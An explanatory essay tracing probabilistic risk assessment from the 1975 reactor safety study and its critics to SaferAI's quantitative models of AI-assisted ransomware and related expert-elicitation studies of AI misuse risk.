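Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a company to calculate how likely a catastrophe is. Engineers began calculating such probabilities for American nuclear plants in the 1970s. The fuel had not yet melted in any commercial plant of the type they studied, so they had no accidents to count. They split the accident into smaller failures, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump, and estimated how likely each one was. Researchers now use the same approach for crimes that people commit with the help of AI.

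### A reactor accident in pieces

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls the task "mind-boggling" because a modern reactor has thousands of safety components. Rasmussen's group spent three years and about $4 million producing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

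The group used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure inside the plant and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and traces it back to the component failures and human errors that could cause it.

Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The emergency cooling system then has to start. Its fault tree shows that it fails if its power supply fails, which happens 1 time in 1,000, or if both of its pumps fail, each of which happens 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that emergency cooling fails is about

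0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0011.

The event tree multiplies this by the chance of a broken pipe, so the probability of melting is 0.001 × 0.0011, or about 1 in 900,000 per reactor-year. If the building around the reactor then fails to hold the radioactivity one time in ten, the probability of a large release is about 1 in 9 million. Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that nobody has seen because plants have many records of failed pumps.

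Rasmussen's group examined thousands of such paths, added up their probabilities, and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The group then estimated how many people would die, using 140,000 combinations of possible releases, weather records and census data.

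| Deaths soon after the accident | Probability per plant per year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |

The group estimated that, with 100 plants, the chance of an accident killing 1,000 people was 1 in a million per year, and compared this to the chance of a meteor killing as many in an American city. It put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. For a core melt, that would mean a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000.

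### Why the regulator withdrew its endorsement

The meteor comparison appeared in an executive summary that many more people read than the full study. The comparison counted only deaths within about a year of an accident. According to another table in the summary, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would also cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total.

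After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the study, asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group was sure the study had "greatly understated the uncertainty". The reviewers blamed thin data, some questionable statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components at once.

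Common-cause failures can greatly change the answer. Suppose one in ten pump failures in the example comes from a shared cause, such as a technician making the same mistake on both pumps. Each pump still fails 1 time in 100, but both now fail together about 1 time in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000. The chance of a meltdown after a broken pipe nearly doubles. An analyst who had records for single pumps only would miss this, just as the analysts of mortgage securities missed how many loans would default together.

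The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress in January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). It said that it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable, and it told its staff not to use the probabilities as the main basis for any decision. Staff could still use them to compare designs, in effect as a ranking, provided they took the criticisms into account.

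The demotion was sensible, because many errors cancel in a comparison. If an analyst understates the failure rate of a valve that two designs share, both risks come out too low, but the safer design will usually still look safer. The Commission also supported using the method more widely, wherever the data were good enough.

Ten weeks after the policy statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident did much to restore the study's reputation, because its list of what could go wrong proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk. Rasmussen's group had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had preoccupied designers. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The American Nuclear Society credits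 the study with identifying key weaknesses behind the accident and calls it the seminal document of probabilistic risk assessment, as the method is now known.

The method now plays a major part in American reactor regulation, alongside what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls "qualitative engineering judgment". Its results depend on what analysts include. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objected that plants' risk studies considered damage to the reactor core but not to the used fuel in storage pools, and that the commission required the calculations without setting minimum standards for them. If two plants' analysts leave out different things, a reader can't reliably compare their figures.

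### What fifty years of operation can show

Rasmussen's group had about 200 reactor-years of American experience, with no meltdowns. American commercial reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one meltdown, at Three Mile Island. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 0.25 meltdowns in that time, with a 22% chance of at least one. The accident therefore neither refutes the estimate nor does much to confirm it. At 1 in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the study's range, we would expect 1.25 meltdowns, and exactly one is less than twice as likely at that rate as at 1 in 20,000.

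The worldwide record is longer but harder to interpret. Reactors of the same broad type have run for something like 15,000 reactor-years. Apart from Three Mile Island, the main accident was at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, where a tsunami knocked out the power and three cores melted. With k meltdowns, the evidence favours the pessimistic rate over the central one by

5ᵏ × e⁻³ to 1,

because the pessimistic rate is five times as high and predicts three more meltdowns (3.75 against 0.75). If we count every melted core, k is 4 and the odds are 31 to 1. If we count Fukushima as one accident, k is 2 and the odds are 1.2 to 1. The formula assumes that meltdowns are independent, and the three at Fukushima plainly were not, so the lower figure is closer to the truth. Half a century of operation has still not shown whether the study's central estimate was about right or five times too low.

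Reactors have also changed since 1975. Rasmussen's group warned readers not to multiply its figure by the 1,000 reactors that some people expected by 2000, because later plants would differ from the ones it had analysed. That warning applies even more to AI, because developers release new models every few months.

### Six steps from a chatbot to a ransom payment

SaferAI, the non-profit that scored companies' safety frameworks, has adapted the reactor engineers' approach to AI. It set out the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in December 2025. Its most detailed example is ransomware, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's files and demand money.

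| Step | What SaferAI did in the ransomware example |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a scenario | Picked gangs of about ten people that attack firms with 75 to 250 employees |
| 2. Split it into parts | Separated the number of gangs, attempts per gang, chance of success and cost per success |
| 3. Estimate a baseline | Estimated each part for a world where AI gives criminals no real help |
| 4. Choose indicators | Picked two sets of hacking tasks that developers use to test AI models |
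| 5. Ask experts | Asked how each part would change if criminals had a model that could solve a given task |
| 6. Simulate | Drew values from the experts' ranges many times over and multiplied them |

The baseline is a short multiplication: 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and a cost of about $0.8 million per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

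The chance of success is itself the product of the gang's chances of completing each stage of the attack, such as getting into the network, taking control of it, copying the files and encrypting them. SaferAI estimated the chance of success at each stage given that the earlier stages had succeeded. This allows for some dependence between stages, which the reactor study had handled badly. SaferAI did not link the chance of success to the number of gangs, although easier attacks should attract more criminals.

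For the indicators, SaferAI used Cybench and BountyBench, which each contain 40 tasks. The tasks in Cybench come from hacking competitions, and those in BountyBench come from real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. An expert looked at a task and estimated, for example, how many gangs there would be if that were the hardest task their AI could reliably solve. For one scenario, every expert made 50 best guesses, each with a range and a written reason, and then did a second round after a discussion.

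Few people have the time and the expertise for this. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. SaferAI also used simulated experts for all nine scenarios, by asking an AI model for estimates in each of five invented professional roles, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence.

### What the models estimated

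*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario in detail. The table gives the yearly loss.

| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves every task in both sets | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

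The top of the range in the first row is about 200 times the bottom. That range is still precise enough to justify a rule that would stop all these attacks for $5 million a year, but not to decide whether to adopt one that would cost $500 million.

The $103 million in the table and the baseline of $102 million were calculated differently, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. The baseline came from multiplying best guesses, while the figure in the table is the peak of a simulated distribution. When ranges stretch much further upwards than downwards, as these do, the average is well above the most likely value. SaferAI therefore compared averages, and on that measure the AI of 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios.

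In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, the expected loss fell. SaferAI attributes this partly to the simulated experts' estimates that current AI would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the attack is unchanged. Some of the apparent fall may therefore come from how the model represented uncertainty.

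On the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts thought AI increased total risk by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than ten times as much. The two groups mostly agreed on probabilities, where the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of gangs, which the simulated experts put up to 70% lower. The simulated experts were also sometimes incoherent, predicting less risk from a model that could solve a harder task, although SaferAI had told them that it could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts also had lapses, with one giving a figure three times lower than the baseline and another giving the same answer for every task.

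SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and considers them more useful for setting priorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave its staff similar advice in 1979. Setting priorities is less safe with SaferAI's numbers, because a comparison between two scenarios is reliable only if the errors in both are similar, and the odd results for espionage suggest that they are not.

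### Data and judgement in one calculation

The figure of ten gangs rests mostly on a chain of assumptions. SaferAI started from reports that one large ransomware operation had 193 affiliates, the gangs that carry out attacks with its software. It assumed 150 affiliates for each of the three biggest operations and 50 for each of five others, or 700 in all. It assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those attacked firms of the right size, that 40% of that group both stole and encrypted files, and that 29% of the gangs still left broke in through software flaws. The result is about ten, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

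| Part of the estimate | Baseline | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 (range 1 to 40) | Published counts, then assumed shares |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (range 75 to 500) | Past activity and a guess at how much ten people can do |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Some industry statistics, mostly judgement |
| Cost per success | $815,000 | Surveys of victims and reports on ransom payments |
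| Effect of AI on each part | Varies with the AI model | Judgement |

SaferAI could check the baseline against one outcome, the total paid in ransoms. Its figures imply that these ten gangs collect about $20 million a year. If every other ransomware criminal earned as much per person, the world total would be about $600 million. A firm that traces cryptocurrency put the total for 2024 at $813 million. The check depends on another guess, that there are about 3,000 ransomware criminals, but it would have revealed an error of a factor of a hundred. No comparable check exists for the effect of AI. SaferAI acknowledges that no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in any of the parts.

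Because the parts are public, a critic can check how much each one affects the total. SaferAI assumed that 30% of victims pay, while one of its sources reported that at least 56% do. Using the higher figure raises the cost per attack by 18%, from $815,000 to about $958,000. Moving the number of gangs from the low end of its range to the high end raises the total from $10 million to $410 million, so people who disagree about the total should first try to settle the number of gangs.

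Reviewers can also catch errors in the parts. SaferAI sent an expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and he knew the facts of the field.

### From a test score to a probability

An earlier pilot shows how weak the link between test scores and harm can be. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looked at a single step of an attack on a large company, the step in which a criminal group creates and installs malicious software. Forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

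In a two-hour online workshop, experts studied five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours to solve. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its AI could solve. They had 15 minutes per task, including time to discuss one another's answers and revise their own. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

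Those ranges come from very few people. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues dropped the responses of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The remaining experts still disagreed widely, which is understandable because solving a competition puzzle is only loosely related to breaking into a company that has a security team. Still, the study connects a test result to a quantity readers can use. A company that reports only that its model "solved 60% of tasks" leaves people who know less about the test to make that connection themselves.

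### Asking for the parts or asking for the whole

SaferAI concedes that splitting up an event can make the estimate worse. An expert who judges whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything she knows about past break-ins. If she has to estimate separate routes instead, the answer will leave out any route that nobody listed. Suppose her direct estimate is 60%, and the model contains two independent routes with chances of 30% and 20%. The model's answer is

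1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%.

The missing 16 points might represent routes such as a bribed employee or a stolen laptop. Analysts can add a term for unlisted routes, but SaferAI set it to zero to keep the model simple. Rasmussen's group also admitted that it could not prove its list of accidents was complete. It had more reason to be confident, though, because a large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, and physicists know what causes fuel to melt. AI misuse has no comparable step that every route must include.

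Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the parts. One might picture a quick attack that is easy to detect, and another a slow one that is hard to detect. Combining the first expert's estimate of speed with the second's estimate of stealth would describe a quick, hard-to-detect attack that neither had in mind. SaferAI reduces this problem by drawing all the values in each simulation run from a single expert.

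Splitting an estimate into parts can make it more or less accurate than a direct guess, depending partly on whether the errors in the parts are independent. Suppose an estimate is the product of four parts, and experts are typically wrong about each by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four (2 to the power of √4). Splitting is then worthwhile if direct guesses are typically wrong by more than that. If the errors all lean the same way, for instance because the experts overrate AI in general, the product is wrong by a factor of 16. An assessor can guard against this by also asking experts to estimate the overall probability directly, and investigating any large difference between that estimate and the product.

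In a July 2025 study of AI and epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate directly the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The estimate was 0.4% if models had that capability but access to them was controlled and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

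A government can use these figures to calculate that the two safeguards together would lower the yearly probability by 1.1 percentage points and save at least 1,100 lives a year in expectation. But the answers don't show how many people the experts thought would try to start an epidemic, or at which step they expected AI to help, so someone who thinks 1.5% is far too high can't tell which assumption to dispute.

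Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but tests showed that a model released in April 2025 had already done so. The condition for the 1.5% estimate was therefore met before the study came out. This mistake is better evidence about the experts' ability to forecast AI progress than about the 1.5% itself, which depends more on how many people want to cause an epidemic and what else stops them.

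### Probability bands for AI systems

SaferAI's method needs a separate model for each scenario, and nine scenarios cover only a small part of cybercrime. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) aims for much broader coverage with less precise numbers. It argues that reactor methods need changing because an AI system, unlike a power grid, does not divide neatly into components with known failure rates, and may also find new ways to fail. The paper compares assessing an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic "could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

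Their assessors therefore start from a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and of the parts of society it could harm. They imagine each item in turn at its highest plausible level, holding the rest fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. They also look at pairs of items, since knowledge of software flaws is more dangerous in a system that has access to a company's network. Then they trace each harm step by step, forwards from the system as in an event tree, and backwards from the damage as in a fault tree. This makes them less likely to miss a scenario, although the method still depends on their ability to think of it.

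For each scenario, the assessors estimate a probability from three factors:

P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone does).

The result is given as a band of odds rather than a single figure because there are no historical data to support more precision. The likelihood scale is thus an anchored scale of probabilities. Severity levels run from marginal to globally catastrophic. A matrix combines likelihood and severity into one of ten risk levels, and a report card summarises the levels for the whole system.

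The final risk level is a rating and has the usual drawbacks of a risk matrix. The assessors could avoid these drawbacks by reporting the odds and severity beside each level, since they have already estimated both.

The bands reflect how thin the evidence is, but multiplying them quickly widens the range. If an assessor can place each of the three factors only between 1% and 10%, the product is anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. That range is precise enough to decide on a safeguard with a break-even point of 1 in 1,000. If the break-even point were 1 in 50,000, the assessor would have to narrow at least one of the factors, and she can see from the formula which ones she could work on.

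### Attackers who adapt and estimates that expire

Unlike reactor pumps, criminals look for new methods. SaferAI notes that one well-known ransomware group used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly just steals them. A model of the older kind of attack would show the risk falling even while the group kept making money. Defenders adapt too, but SaferAI left out any new defences because it assumed that attackers adopt AI faster. It also assumed that criminals have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities. If safeguards kept out half of them, the number of AI-assisted gangs would fall, though some of those shut out would switch to another AI model.

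Averages also hide the rarest and worst attacks. SaferAI's experts gave ranges for the average yearly loss, but readers can infer little from those ranges about the chance of a single $50 billion attack. Rasmussen's table was better suited to catastrophes because it gave separate probabilities for 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. SaferAI agrees that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, and recommends modelling extreme losses separately.

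The estimates also go out of date as models improve. In May 2024, a leading model solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. SaferAI's row for the best models of autumn 2025 described criminals whose AI could solve about 55%. By August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was able to break into many well-defended critical systems without human help.

SaferAI planned for some of this by tying its estimates to test results instead of to named models, so an assessor can test a new model and look up the matching estimate without consulting the experts again. Assessors can also correct the baseline as new figures on ransom payments come in, and if the risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage that never appears, they will know that something in it is wrong. But the experts gave no estimates for AI models that can do more than solve every task in the two sets. For those, an assessor has to find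 harder tests and ask the experts for new estimates.
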